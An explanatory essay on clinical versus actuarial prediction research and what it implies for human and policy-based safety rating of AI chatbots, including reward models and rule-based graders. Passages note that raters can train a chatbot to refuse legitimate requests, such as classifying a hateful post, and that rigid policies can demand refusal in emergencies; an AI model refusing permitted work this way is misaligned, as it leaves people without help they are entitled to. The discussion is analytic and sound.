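# Clinical versus actuarial judgment and the exceptional-case problem for AI safety raters

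## Rating by rule and rating by judgment

Clinical judgment and actuarial judgment are two ways of reaching a verdict from the facts of a case. A parole board uses clinical judgment when it reads a prisoner's file, discusses it and concludes that he will probably stay out of trouble. A clerk uses an actuarial rule when adding up points for age, type of offence and previous convictions, then looking up how often earlier prisoners with the same total reoffended. Psychologists have compared the two for most of a century, and the comparison became a lasting controversy with the psychologist Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*.

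Companies that build AI chatbots now face a similar choice when they check whether a chatbot's answers are safe. They can ask people how harmful the answers seem, or they can write a policy and have a language model (a program that reads and produces text) check each answer against it. A famous objection in the older debate is that a rule can't handle unusual cases its makers never thought of. That objection seems especially strong for chatbots, because users can type anything.

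### What safety ratings are for

A language model first learns to continue text from a very large body of it. This doesn't settle which requests the model should refuse, so developers teach it that afterwards. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the AI company OpenAI, describes the standard sequence. Developers first fine-tune the model on sample conversations. People then rank alternative answers to the same request, and developers use the rankings to train a reward model, a second model that scores answers. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model being trained produces answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely.

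Raters' choices therefore shape the chatbot indirectly, through a reward model that also scores answers no person has read. This means a quirk among the raters can spread beyond the answers they saw. When Mu and colleagues had annotators rank replies to users who wrote about self-harm, some favoured replies that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which doesn't help users in other countries. The paper gives this as an example of raters falling back on their own leanings when instructions leave things open. Fixing such a problem often means collecting or relabelling data, which is slow and expensive.

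People also use ratings to check other raters. To find out whether a language model grades well, they need answers with labels they trust. OpenAI's researchers marked by hand which of a list of short statements were true of each of 518 model-written answers, then tuned the grader's instructions against those labels. The hand labels were the criterion, the outcome or label used to score a judgment as right or wrong. In Meehl's field, the criterion was typically a later event, such as a parolee's arrest.

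Finally, ratings affect which requests a chatbot refuses, and they can lead it to refuse too many or too few. A moderator may paste in a hateful post and ask the chatbot to classify it. If raters have marked down every answer that touches hateful material, the chatbot may learn to refuse this legitimate request. If raters are lax, it may learn to write hateful posts on request. Mu and colleagues call this area the "safety boundary". They deliberately include requests from it in the training data and treat compliance as the correct response to those that only resemble unsafe requests.

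### One answer, rated twice

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to get into a neighbour's car without the key, and the chatbot produces two candidate answers. In one, it briefly apologises and says it can't help. In the other, it refuses without apologising and tells the user he ought to be ashamed of himself.

A person asked which of the two responses is less harmful might pick the scolding one because she thinks it could deter a thief. She might pick the short one because insulting people also does some harm, and the user may only have lost a key he had borrowed. Or she might see no harm in either and choose more or less at random. All three are reasonable ways to interpret the question. Her choice is a holistic harmlessness rating, which is a person's overall judgment of how harmful a response is, or which of two is less harmful, made without a detailed policy. The training data records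 only which response she preferred.

A policy-conditioned grader is a language model that receives a written safety policy and judges whether a response complies with it. In the example policy in Mu and colleagues, a content policy sorts requests into areas (erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice, self-harm) and finer categories within each area, and a behaviour policy assigns each category one of three response types. A "hard refusal" contains only a brief apology and a statement of inability. A "soft refusal" is more tailored. For example, a person asking about methods of self-harm gets an empathetic reply that acknowledges their emotional state but withholds the methods. The third type is to comply.

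Suppose the car question counts as criminal advice and calls for a hard refusal. The grader then checks, yes or no, whether each response contains a short apology, states unambiguously that it can't comply, criticises the user or his morals, and provides any part of what he asked for. Both responses refuse unambiguously and provide nothing he asked for. The short one also apologises, while the scolding one criticises him and doesn't apologise. The policy ranks a refusal without judgmental language above a refusal with it, and both above an answer that explains how to open the car, so the short response wins. Somebody who dislikes this result can find the clause that produced it and argue about that clause.

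Both people and machines can rate by rule or by judgment. Mu and colleagues sketch the kind of instructions that researchers write for human annotators, who rate answers on a scale from 1 to 7. A short apology with a statement of inability gets a 7, each undesirable quality takes off a point, and anything that contains the forbidden content gets a 1. An annotator who follows these instructions to the letter is doing roughly what the grader did. Constitutional AI, a training method from the AI company Anthropic, had a language model compare answers under general guidelines such as "choose the response that is less harmful". No specific rule settles that choice, and Mu and colleagues think the guidelines leave the model a great deal of discretion over what harm is.

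### Meehl's question

Meehl addressed a version of this confusion seventy years ago by strictly defining what he was comparing. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, restates the question in modern terms. Given a small set of possible outcomes and a fixed collection of data about a case, the question is whether an actuarial rule or clinical judgment gives the more accurate verdict. The examples are decisions about whether to admit an applicant to law school, parole a prisoner, or hospitalise a depressed patient to prevent a suicide. Both methods use the same information and are judged by how often they are right.

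The restriction to a short list of outcomes matters because Meehl thought clinical expertise was indispensable for open-ended questions. Rating meets this restriction because a question like "Which of these two answers is less harmful?" has two possible replies, or three with a tie. Writing the safety policy is open-ended, so Meehl's question doesn't cover whether a rule could do it.

The three terms in the dispute have fairly exact meanings, and everyday usage blurs all of them.

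In clinical judgment, a person combines information in their head, without a stated procedure. The word "clinical" comes from the psychologists and psychiatrists who first argued about it, but people in any profession can exercise clinical judgment, including a dean weighing applications and a crowdworker choosing between two chatbot answers. The judgment is still clinical if the person discusses it with colleagues. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) counts case conferences as part of the clinical method.

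A mechanical rule is a fully specified procedure that always gives the same output for the same input. Recht treats the term as a synonym for "algorithm" and gives the example of eligibility for a tax credit, which depends on hard thresholds for income and expenses. A rule can be mechanical without being good, as with "Deny parole to everyone whose surname begins with M". Grove and Meehl define the term almost as broadly, including anything from an optimised statistical formula to a single, perhaps arbitrary, cut-off, as long as the predictions are precisely reproducible.

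An actuarial rule is a mechanical rule whose form or weights are based on recorded relations between data and outcomes. An insurer's mortality table is an obvious example. Another is an equation that predicts first-year college grades from an aptitude score and a school record, if somebody set its weights using earlier students' college grades. The tax-credit threshold is not actuarial, because a legislature chose it without basing it on recorded outcomes. A written safety policy might easily not be actuarial for the same reason.

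Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, point out that "clinical" and "statistical" (their word for actuarial) name ways of combining data, whatever the data's source. The names also don't depend on who or what does the combining. A psychiatrist who looks up her patient's score in a table of past recoveries, and goes by the table, has used an actuarial method. Conversely, suppose a programmer asks an experienced psychologist what he concludes from each pattern of answers on a personality test, and writes a program that prints the same conclusions. The program is a mechanical rule, because the same answers always yield the same printout. But nobody has checked the conclusions against what happened to the patients, so the program only automates the psychologist's clinical judgment, and its consistency is no evidence that he was right.

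A computer grader that applies a written policy could work like this program, with the policy's authors in the psychologist's place. It could be closer to the mortality table if somebody has fitted it to good records. If it gives different verdicts on the same answer on different runs, it could fail to be a mechanical rule even though a computer does the grading.

Grove and Meehl argue that an organisation cannot avoid choosing between the two methods by using both. In their example, a formula predicts that a dental school applicant named Jones will succeed, while the admissions committee, working from the same file, predicts that he will fail. The school cannot both admit him and turn him away. The two methods can inform each other while people are developing them, but once they disagree about a particular case, somebody has to follow one of them. The same problem arises in a training run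 when a rater prefers one answer and the grader scores the other higher. Either rating can be the one that counts, and even averaging the two scores is a further rule that somebody has to choose.

### Collecting information and combining it

Every judgment of this kind involves collecting facts and combining them into a verdict. Meehl's dispute is about the combining. In *Meehl's contribution to clinical versus statistical prediction*, a review of his work on the subject, Grove and Lloyd call the distinction "crucial", and many bad arguments on both sides come from ignoring it.

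Grove and Meehl reject the common assumption that rules go with numbers and test scores while judgment goes with interviews and impressions. A psychologist who looks over a page of test scores and forms an impression is combining numerical data clinically. A formula can use a nurse's note that a patient seems "withdrawn", or a skilled clinician's rating on a scale. One early scale for psychiatric patients took a psychiatrist's opinion on whether the patient had an "anal" or an "oral" character and added it to the other items like any other number. The case for actuarial rules is therefore compatible with believing that nobody notices things as well as an experienced nurse. It concerns only who or what should combine the observations.

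In the car example, noticing that the second answer scolds the user is collecting, and deciding how much the scolding should count against an otherwise proper refusal is combining. The person who gave a holistic rating did both at once, so the rating doesn't separate them. In the version above, the grader kept them apart, because the model only answered yes or no to each narrow question and a ranking written in advance combined the answers. If the same model were given the whole policy and asked for a single verdict, it would do both, and the verdict wouldn't show them separately.

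Rating by rule and rating by judgment are not always easy to separate. Dawes and colleagues concede that practically every input to a statistical model already involves some human judgment. They admit that it isn't always clear where coding stops and integration starts, for example whether an overall impression (a "gestalt characteristic") is an input to the formula or a clinical combination made before the formula is applied. Many inputs to safety ratings are like this. Whether a reply is "judgmental" depends on its wording, its tone and what the user wrote, so whoever answers yes or no has already done some weighing. "Harmful" is a harder case, because a grader that has to answer "is this response harmful?" must make the whole safety judgment to supply one input.

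### Exceptions, and what has to be true for people to help with them

If the request in the car example added that the user's two-year-old is locked inside on a hot day, and that the user and the neighbour share the car, raters following the policy would still classify it as criminal advice and prefer the short refusal. Almost anyone reading the request would say that the refusal is now the worse answer.

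This is a broken-leg case, in which a rare, decisive fact missing from the rule reverses the rule's conclusion. The name comes from Meehl's example of a moviegoer who has just broken his leg. If a rater marks the refusal down despite the policy, she makes an override, a human decision to replace the rule's verdict in a particular case. The request is probably also a novel request, one unlike those the policy was written for. The policy does give an answer here, though a bad one, so this is not a coverage gap, a kind of request for which the written policy gives no answer. An example of a gap is a user who asks how to stop taking a prescribed drug overnight. None of the four areas in Mu and colleagues' example policy covers this, and they say a production policy would need many more categories. If a developer treats whatever the policy leaves out as permitted, the chatbot will answer, even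 though nobody considered whether it should.

These distinctions matter because a grader can flag a gap fairly easily by reporting that no clause applies. When the wording happens to cover a novel request, someone has to notice that the request is novel without that signal.

An appealing way to divide the work is to have a rule rate ordinary requests and people rate unusual ones. Whether human raters do add value mainly on novel requests depends on two questions that need separate evidence. The first is whether the older finding that mechanical rules usually match or beat experts carries over to safety rating. It may not. In the older studies, researchers could mostly check predictions against what later happened to the parolee or the student, while a harmlessness rating can usually be checked only against another person's label. The rules in those studies were also often actuarial, which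 a written policy may not be. If the finding doesn't carry over, people might be worth having on routine requests too.

The other question is whether people really do better than rules on exceptional cases. The toddler locked in a car was chosen as an obvious exception, but a rater at work isn't told which requests are exceptional. She has to pick them out from many that only look exceptional, since users do invent emergencies to get an answer, and then judge them better than the policy would have. A rater could handle real emergencies very well and still do net harm by treating too many ordinary requests as emergencies.

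## How mechanical rules have compared with experts

Meehl's 1954 book set conditions for a fair comparison between a rule and an expert, and many disputes about the later evidence concern whether a particular study met them. Dawes and colleagues consider two conditions most important. The rule and the expert must predict from exactly the same data, and chance patterns in the cases used to build the rule must not inflate its measured accuracy.

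A formula can fit chance patterns in the cases used to build it. Suppose a researcher has files on 50 parolees and tests 40 facts from each as predictors. Some of those facts will correlate with reoffending by chance, and a formula that relies on them will predict well for these 50 parolees and much worse for the next 50. The usual remedy is cross-validation, in which the researcher builds the rule on one set of cases and scores it on another. Dawes and colleagues also accept rules built on samples so large that chance hardly matters, and rules that give every factor the same weight, because nobody has tuned those weights to a sample.

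Researchers have broken the same-data condition more often, usually by giving the expert everything the rule has plus something extra, such as an interview. Grove and Meehl found no study that gave the rule more data than the clinician. A win for the rule therefore can't be explained by the expert having less information, but an expert who wins may have either combined the facts better or had better facts that the rule could also have used.

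### Parole, grades and shock therapy

In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 men paroled from three Illinois prisons. He chose 21 facts from their records, including age, type of offence, previous offences and whether the man had ever held a job. Each man got one point for every fact that experts considered a good sign, and the total was the prediction. The method worked well at the extremes. According to Recht, only one of the 68 men with at least 16 good signs offended again, while 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five did.

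Prison psychiatrists also sorted the men into likely violators, unlikely violators and uncertain cases. Recht gives figures for two of them. When they predicted success, the first was right 85% of the time and the second 80%, compared with 86% for Burgess's tally with ten good signs as the cut-off. When they predicted failure, the first was right 30% of the time and the second 51%, compared with 51% for the tally. The tally therefore did about as well as the better psychiatrist on each kind of prediction. Grove and Meehl, who count three psychiatrists, say they were slightly better than the tally at predicting success and much worse at predicting failure. On either account, the psychiatrists had the easier job, because they left a sizeable fraction of the men undecided while the tally classified everyone.

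In Sarbin's 1943 study, college counsellors who interviewed students were no more accurate than an equation at predicting first-year grades. This bears on the objection that a mechanical rule uses only a person's file, while an expert can talk to them. The equation used an aptitude score and a school record. The counsellors had both of those, plus another interviewer's notes, interest and personality inventories, several more tests, an eight-page form about the student's home and hobbies, and their own interview with the student. They did about as well as the equation for women, but the equation did better for men, by 8% in predicted variance.

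Parole interviewers in Pennsylvania did worse than the counsellors. Dawes and colleagues describe a study by John Carroll and others of 743 parole decisions from 1977 and 1978, with a one-year follow-up in which about a quarter of the parolees failed. The interviewers rated each man's prospects and the risk he posed, and no rating had a correlation above .06 with any outcome. A model using three facts (the type of offence, the number of convictions and recent violations of prison rules) reached .22. The interviewers had all three facts available. The model was still a weak predictor, since a correlation of .22 accounts for only about 5% of the variation in outcomes.

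The Pennsylvania study also helps answer the objection that these comparisons are artificial. *Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared* (2004), a set of notes that a statistician has kept updating, suggests that the experiments may not reproduce the natural conditions of clinical judgment, and calls for comparing clinicians' normal judgments with a model's on a representative sample of actual cases. In Pennsylvania, the parole interviewers were officials making real recommendations, and the board followed all but one of them.

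Wittman's 1941 study of electroshock therapy for schizophrenia also used judgments from ordinary practice. The hospital staff predicted each patient's outcome at a diagnostic conference before treatment, and Wittman's 30-item scale, which included "anal" or "oral" character as an item, predicted the same thing. The scale correctly predicted the outcome for 90% of the patients who went into remission, against 52% for the staff, and for 85% of those who didn't improve, against 49%. Across all 343 patients, the scale was right for roughly 81% and the staff for roughly 45%. The outcome measure probably favoured the staff, because a staff meeting also decided afterwards how well each patient had done, and staff who remembered a forecast may have judged the outcome to match it.

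Meehl's 1954 review found about 20 comparisons of clinical and statistical prediction. Grove and Meehl say the statistical method did as well or better in every one, after a correction to a study that Meehl had originally scored for the clinicians. In 1957 Meehl counted 27 studies, a tally that became known as his box score. The statistical method was clearly better in 17, the two methods were about equal in 10, and the clinicians were better in none.

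Meehl and his followers also count ties in the rule's favour, arguing that a rule is cheaper. Meehl once estimated that a case conference at a Veterans Administration hospital cost at least 12 times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula. This is a reasonable argument about money, but it isn't evidence about accuracy, and the clinician is sometimes cheaper. Grove and Meehl mention a commercial service that interpreted a personality test by computer for about $30. A clinician earning $30 an hour usually took 10 to 40 minutes to do the same job, so a tie in accuracy would favour the clinician.

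### Three contests on the same material

Most of the studies above gave the expert extra information. Goldberg's 1965 study of the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a long questionnaire that scores a person on several scales, is a cleaner test. Clinicians used the resulting profiles of scores to help decide whether a psychiatric patient was neurotic or psychotic. Goldberg tried many ways of combining the scores and arrived at a simple rule: add three of the scales, subtract two others, and call the patient psychotic if the result is 45 or more.

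He then tested the rule on 861 new profiles and gave the same profiles to 29 judges, who ranged from trainees to experienced psychologists. The rule matched the patient's actual diagnosis in 70% of cases, compared with 62% for the average judge and 67% for the best. The comparison met both of Meehl's conditions, since the rule and the judges used the same scores and the rule was tested on new cases. But the task was artificial, because a clinician would normally meet the patient. Other clinicians had also made the diagnoses, so the 70% measures agreement with them, not with an independent test for psychosis.

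The 67% for the best judge also needs care, because he was identified from Goldberg's data after the fact, and the best of 29 people will usually have had some luck. Cross-validation removes this kind of luck from a rule, and a fair test of the best judge would give him a new batch of profiles. Grove and Meehl make a similar argument against clinicians who say the findings don't apply to them. If 20 studies test about 100 clinicians and one or two beat the formula, a clinician who has never kept a record of his predictions has little reason to think he is among them.

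Rules have also outperformed experienced clinicians, though another common objection is that researchers test beginners. Leli and Filskov (1984) had both inexperienced and experienced clinicians diagnose progressive brain dysfunction from intelligence-test results. A rule built on one group of patients identified 83% of new cases correctly, compared with 63% for the inexperienced clinicians and 58% for the experienced ones. The difference between the two groups of clinicians is too small to suggest that experience does harm, but it gives no sign that experience helps with this task. Grove and Meehl report that, across the literature as a whole, neither years of experience nor years of professional training made much difference to how clinicians fared against rules.

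In Einhorn's 1972 study of Hodgkin's disease, then a fatal cancer, pathologists rated biopsy slides on nine features they considered relevant and gave each slide an overall severity rating. The overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived. Formulas that combined the nine feature ratings predicted survival modestly but significantly on cases that Einhorn had held back for validation. The pathologists had noticed features that helped predict survival, but they lost that information when they combined their observations into an overall rating.

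The comparison is a little unfair to the pathologists, though. Einhorn fitted the formulas to survival time, while the pathologists rated severity, and the patients with the most severe disease don't necessarily die soonest. The pathologists might have done better if he had asked them to forecast survival directly. This doesn't affect the finding that their detailed observations carried information.

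### What the two meta-analyses counted

A box score depends on which studies its author finds and what he counts as a win. Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000) tried to handle both more rigorously in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*, a meta-analysis whose results Grove and Meehl had previewed in 1996. They looked for every study in English since the 1920s that predicted human behaviour or a health-related outcome and reported the accuracy of at least one human prediction and one mechanical one. They found 136 studies with 617 comparisons. The predictions covered medical diagnosis, job training, business failure, violence and many other subjects, and the human judges ranged from people with no experience to medical specialists.

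They excluded studies in which the two methods made predictions about different people, and comparisons in which clinicians could decline to judge hard cases while the rule could not. The clinician had to have all the information the rule used, but could have more. They converted all results to a common scale and took the median difference within each study, so that a study with a hundred comparisons counted once.

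They counted a difference as a win only if it reached 0.1 on this scale, a threshold that Grove and Meehl admit is somewhat arbitrary. That is the difference between, for example, a clinician who is right 50% of the time and a rule that is right 60% of the time, or between correlations with the outcome of .50 and .57. Recht gives the threshold as about five percentage points, but that is correct only when accuracy is already high, such as 90% against 95%.

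By this standard, 63 studies favoured rules, 65 showed about equal accuracy, and 8 favoured clinicians. The counts in the 1996 preview were 64, 64 and 8. Rules therefore usually match or beat experts, but shortening this to "rules beat experts" is misleading because nearly half the studies found about equal accuracy.

Grove and Meehl had hoped the eight exceptions would reveal areas in which clinicians did better, but they found none. The eight studies came from different fields, involved different kinds of clinician and had no obvious feature in common. Grove and Meehl think the most likely explanation is chance, together with the extra information that the clinicians had. But clinicians had extra information in most of the 136 studies, so this advantage can't by itself explain why these eight differed from the rest, and chance must account for much of the difference. Grove and Meehl also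 point out that, if the two methods were equally accurate, far more than eight studies should have favoured clinicians by chance.

Ægisdóttir, White and colleagues (2006), in *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project*, looked only at predictions by mental health practitioners. They derived 92 effect sizes from 67 studies spanning 56 years of research, and found "somewhat greater accuracy" for statistical methods overall. In the most stringent studies, which supplied 48 effect sizes, the gain in accuracy was 13%. Recht reports that 52% of those 48 favoured statistical methods, 38% were about equal and 10% favoured clinicians.

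The two reviews agree closely, but they drew on much of the same psychological research, so they are not independent confirmations. Ægisdóttir and colleagues also found that the size of the advantage depended on what was being predicted, where the data came from, the kind of formula and how much information each side had. The gain was larger for violent or criminal behaviour, at 17%, according to a post from Palo Alto University. In the review by Grove, Zald and colleagues, the average advantage was about 10%, according to the same post, and it was much larger in roughly a third of the comparisons.

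The typical advantage of mechanical rules is easy to miss in practice. In a study by Libby, loan officers tried to identify which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. They were right 74% of the time, and a statistical method was right 82% of the time. An officer judging 60 firms would make about five more mistakes than the method. She probably wouldn't notice unless someone kept count, but the difference would matter to a bank with thousands of loans.

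### Group statistics and the single person

Many clinicians object to using rules based on groups to make predictions about individuals. Recht quotes the psychologist Gordon Allport, who argued in 1942 that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, a particular delinquent from a broken home doesn't have an 80% chance of reoffending. In Allport's view, he will certainly reoffend or certainly not, and someone who knew all the causes could say which. But nobody at a parole hearing knows all the causes, so the clinician's prediction is also uncertain.

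Grove and Meehl ask how a patient would react if a doctor answered a question about an operation's death rate by saying that the patient was unique and shouldn't want to be a mere statistic. They also imagine a dictator who forces a prisoner to play Russian roulette and choose between two revolvers, one with a single live round and the other with five. The prisoner would be foolish to ignore the odds, even though he will pull the trigger only once. The epidemiologist Bradford Hill argued that if every patient really were unique, a clinician's memories of earlier patients would be as useless as the statistics.

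Grove and Meehl accept that it is difficult to decide which group to use. A parolee may be a first offender, a man under 25 and a heroin user, and each of those groups may have a different rate of reoffending. Statisticians call this the reference class problem. It affects a clinician who compares the man with others she remembers as much as it affects a table, although the table at least shows which group its author chose.

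Recht makes a different criticism, which is that these studies judge a method by its average success over many cases. Suppose that nine in ten parolees with identical recorded data stay out of trouble. Predicting success for all of them gives the best average score. A psychiatrist who has the same data and predicts that some of them will fail can beat this only by luck. Recht argues that a statistical rule is almost bound to win once both sides have accepted the same data and an average score.

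This argument assumes that the future resembles the past and that there are enough records to estimate the rates. Either assumption can fail for a rule used in practice, so the empirical studies are still useful. But Recht is right that judging by the average is a choice. It suits a parole board or a bank, which makes the same decision thousands of times. It is less obviously suited to a case in which one mistake could be much worse than all the others, unless the scoring gives that mistake more weight.

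### Newer evidence, and medicine as the weak spot

Later reviews have mostly supported Meehl where the task is to predict how people will behave. In hiring, Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues (2013) found in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* that mechanical combinations of applicants' data correlated .44 with later job performance, against .28 when people combined the data in their heads. This gap is bigger than the older reviews would suggest. In criminal justice, a pooled analysis of 31 studies and 45,673 judgments of risk found that scores from assessment tools predict violent, sexual and general reoffending better than unstructured judgments do, even after allowing for the risk of bias in the studies.

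Dawes and colleagues acknowledge some exceptions in medicine. In a 1989 study of intensive care, a hospital doctor's predictions were better than those of APACHE-II, a system that scores how ill a patient is. In another study from the same year, doctors diagnosed better than a formula based on Bayes' theorem, which updates the probability of a disease as evidence comes in. In both studies the doctors had seen the patients, so they may have had information that the scoring system and the formula lacked. A later version of APACHE-II, APACHE-III, beat doctors at predicting which intensive-care patients would survive to leave hospital. This fits the view that the doctors in the earlier studies did better because they had better information, although it is only one case.

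Diagnostic rules are a more serious problem for the general finding. The few studies that have tested such rules and doctors on the same patients, against an objective standard of who had the disease, have rarely found the rules to be better. They usually show a trade-off in which one method clears more patients as healthy but also misses more diagnoses. A doctor who sends nearly everyone with chest pain for further tests will miss few heart attacks but clear few patients, and a rule with a higher threshold for testing will do the reverse. The two may be equally good at telling sick people from healthy ones and differ only in their threshold for further testing. Similarly, a rater who marks down more chatbot answers than a written policy does may simply be stricter, and counting their disagreements won't show whether she is also more accurate.

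Some doctors go further and say that decision rules do harm. *Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared* lists Justin Morgenstern's essay "Clinical decision rules are ruining medicine" among the things its author has yet to work through. According to these notes, if Morgenstern is right, the rules he discusses seem useless and possibly harmful, and their makers did not develop them in a statistically responsible way. Even then, a rule that adds nothing for a good doctor might bring a bad one up to a higher standard, though this would be very hard to test. Most studies in this literature compare a rule with the average clinician or with whoever was available, so they provide little evidence about that possibility.

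## Why a consistent rule beats a knowledgeable judge

The psychiatrists in Burgess's study knew far more about prisoners than a tally of 21 facts could include, yet the tally did about as well as the better of them. Experts may do worse than a rule because they apply their knowledge unevenly, give the facts the wrong weights, or have little chance to learn from their mistakes. Recht offers a different kind of explanation, an objection to average scores, and supports it with a short derivation.

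### The same file on a different day

Clinicians get bored, tired, ill and distracted, so they sometimes give different verdicts on identical files. Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus Model of Man*, pointed out that this random variation can only make a clinician less accurate, since it has nothing to do with the patient. He wondered whether he could remove it and keep what the clinician knew.

Psychologists measure the loss with the lens model, which they owe to the psychologist Egon Brunswik. A judge sees a fixed set of facts, called cues, about each of many cases. The researcher then fits two weighted sums to the cues. One predicts the actual outcomes as closely as possible, and the other predicts the judge's verdicts. In 1964 Tucker put the relation between them into one equation:

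$$r_a = G\,R_e\,R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

- $r_a$ is the judge's validity, the correlation between her judgments and the outcomes.
- $R_e$ is predictability, or how closely the best weighted sum of the cues follows the outcomes.
- $R_s$ is consistency, or how closely her verdicts follow the weighted sum that describes her.
- $G$ is the knowledge match, the correlation between the predictions of the two sums. It is high if her weights resemble the ones that predict the outcome.
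- $C$ is the correlation between what the two sums leave unexplained. It is above zero if she responds to something real that the sums miss, such as a fact outside the list or a telling combination of cues.

Suppose a parole interviewer has a knowledge match of 0.9, the outcomes have a predictability of 0.6, her consistency is 0.7, and $C$ is zero. Her validity is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7, or about 0.38. A weighted sum that describes her verdicts always gives the same answer for the same file, so its consistency is 1 and its validity is 0.9 × 0.6, or 0.54. The sum accounts for about twice as much of the variation in outcomes as she does (29% against 14%), although it contains no knowledge beyond hers.

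The copy does lose whatever $C$ contributed. With these numbers, the interviewer would outperform her copy if $C$ were above about 0.28. So an erratic judge who notices things that matter could still outperform her copy, and experiments are needed to find out how common such judges are.

Goldberg studied 29 clinicians who had tried to tell psychotic from neurotic patients using 861 personality profiles. He built a copy of each clinician by fitting a weighted sum of the 11 scales to that clinician's verdicts, without using the patients' diagnoses. Measured against the diagnoses, the average clinician had a validity of .28 and the average copy .31, and 86% of the copies beat the clinician they came from. When he built the copies from only a seventh of the profiles and tested them on the rest, 79% still beat their clinicians.

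The result is robust, but the gain is small. In these data $G$ averaged .68, $R_e$ was .46, $R_s$ averaged .77 and $C$ averaged .08. Perfect consistency adds about .07 to the average clinician's validity of .28, but losing $C$ subtracts nearly .05. A weighted sum fitted to the diagnoses themselves reached .46. Most of the gap between .28 and .46 therefore comes from the knowledge match, $G$. The clinicians gave the scales the wrong weights, and applying those weights with perfect consistency would still have left them well behind the fitted sum.

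$R_s$ also measures consistency imperfectly, because a judge who always applies the same complicated pattern will appear inconsistent when modeled with a simple sum. *Nonlinear models of clinical judgment*, a later reanalysis of the same judgments, found that models using the scatter of scores within a profile described the clinicians better than a linear model did. Some of what looked like noise was therefore probably habit, and the small positive $C$ suggests that the habit helped a little.

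Other studies mostly agree with Goldberg's. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, pooled lens model results from 259 task settings and found an average validity of .55 for judges and .64 for their copies. Most of these were laboratory tasks, many with only two or three cues. The copies' advantage was smaller when judges were experienced or had to find the cues themselves instead of reading them off a list.

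*The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) covers only tasks resembling real decisions and excludes studies in which judges got feedback. "Bootstrapping" here means replacing a judge with her copy. The copies again did better overall, but not in every study. In one, by Grebstein, clinicians and a group of students estimated people's IQs from their responses to the Rorschach inkblot test, and both groups beat their copies by .14 or more. In another study of the same task, by Todd, the copies won by .05. The copies' advantage was larger where the criterion was objective than where it was a test score or another person's opinion. This is a reason for caution with safety ratings, since their criterion is usually somebody's label.

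Averaging several judges' verdicts also reduces random error. The average verdict of Goldberg's 29 clinicians had a validity of .35, higher than the typical model of a single clinician, and modelling that average didn't improve it (.33). But this requires 29 people to read every file.

A reward model is something like a copy of this kind. It learns from raters' choices without any outside outcome and scores every answer by the same standard, so it can smooth out a rater's temporary lapses. Cronbach and Gleser, whom Goldberg quotes, warned in 1965 that a model of judges who share a misconception will repeat it. The annotators who favoured US hotline numbers shared such a misconception, and greater consistency would not have corrected it.

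### Knowing which facts to add

In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes argued that people are good at picking out the facts that matter and bad at combining them. For example, one applicant to a graduate programme has a test score of 750 and a grade average of 3.3, and another has 680 and 3.7. Nearly everyone agrees that a better score should make up for worse grades to some extent. But few people on an admissions committee know how widely scores and grades vary among applicants, or how well either predicts success, so they can't say how much weight each should get.

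Robyn Dawes called a weighted sum "proper" if its weights were chosen to predict the criterion as well as possible, and "improper" if they came from anywhere else. A model that copies a judge is improper because its weights come from the judge. Sums with equal or random weights are also improper.

Dawes and Corrigan tried all of these on five data sets. They first put every variable on a common scale and decided whether it should count for or against. For the random models, they then chose the size of each weight at random, 10,000 times for each data set. The figures below are correlations with the criterion.

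| Prediction | Judges | Copies of judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, new cases | Best possible weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 | .46 | .46 |
| Students' grades (Illinois judges) | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 | .57 | .69 |
| Students' grades (Oregon judges) | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 | .57 | .69 |
| Faculty ratings of graduate students | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 | .38 | .54 |
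| Values assigned to ellipses | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 | not given | .97 |

The random models did about as well as the copies of the judges, or better, in four of the five sets, and equal weights beat the copies in all five. If Goldberg's copies had succeeded by capturing an expert's sense of which facts matter most, random weights should have done worse. The copies seem to have kept little more than whether each fact raises or lowers the prediction. The evidence is thinner than five rows suggest, since the two rows on grades concern the same 90 students, and Dawes could compare the admissions committee's ratings with later faculty ratings for only 23 of 111 students.

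Equal weights do well partly because changing the weights changes the answers very little. Suppose two cues, X and Y, are on the same scale, and one person counts X double while another counts Y double. If X and Y are unrelated, the two people's totals still correlate at .80. If X and Y correlate at .50, as school grades and test scores might, the totals correlate at about .93. Dawes borrows the term "flat maximum" for this. Any sensible weights perform nearly as well as the best ones, provided that no cue counts in the wrong direction.

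Fitted weights also pick up chance patterns in the cases used to fit them. According to Dawes, a researcher may need 15 or 20 cases for every cue before fitted weights beat equal ones on new cases. That is why equal weights predicted better than fitted ones in the three student rows. The last column overstates how well the best weights predict, because they were tested on the same cases used to set them.

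The first row is the exception. Equal weights on all 11 personality scales reached only .34, against .46 for fitted weights. But Goldberg's simple formula reached .44 with equal weights on only five of the scales, so the loss came mainly from including scales that didn't help. Somebody has to choose the cues, and choosing them poorly reduces accuracy more than weighting them poorly does.

Two experimenters assigned each ellipse in a set a value based on its size, shape and shade, using a formula that multiplied the features together in pairs. People who practiced estimating the values, with feedback after every trial, reached a correlation of .84 with the true values. Adding the three features gave .97. Adding works well when more of each feature always means a higher value, even if the true formula multiplies them.

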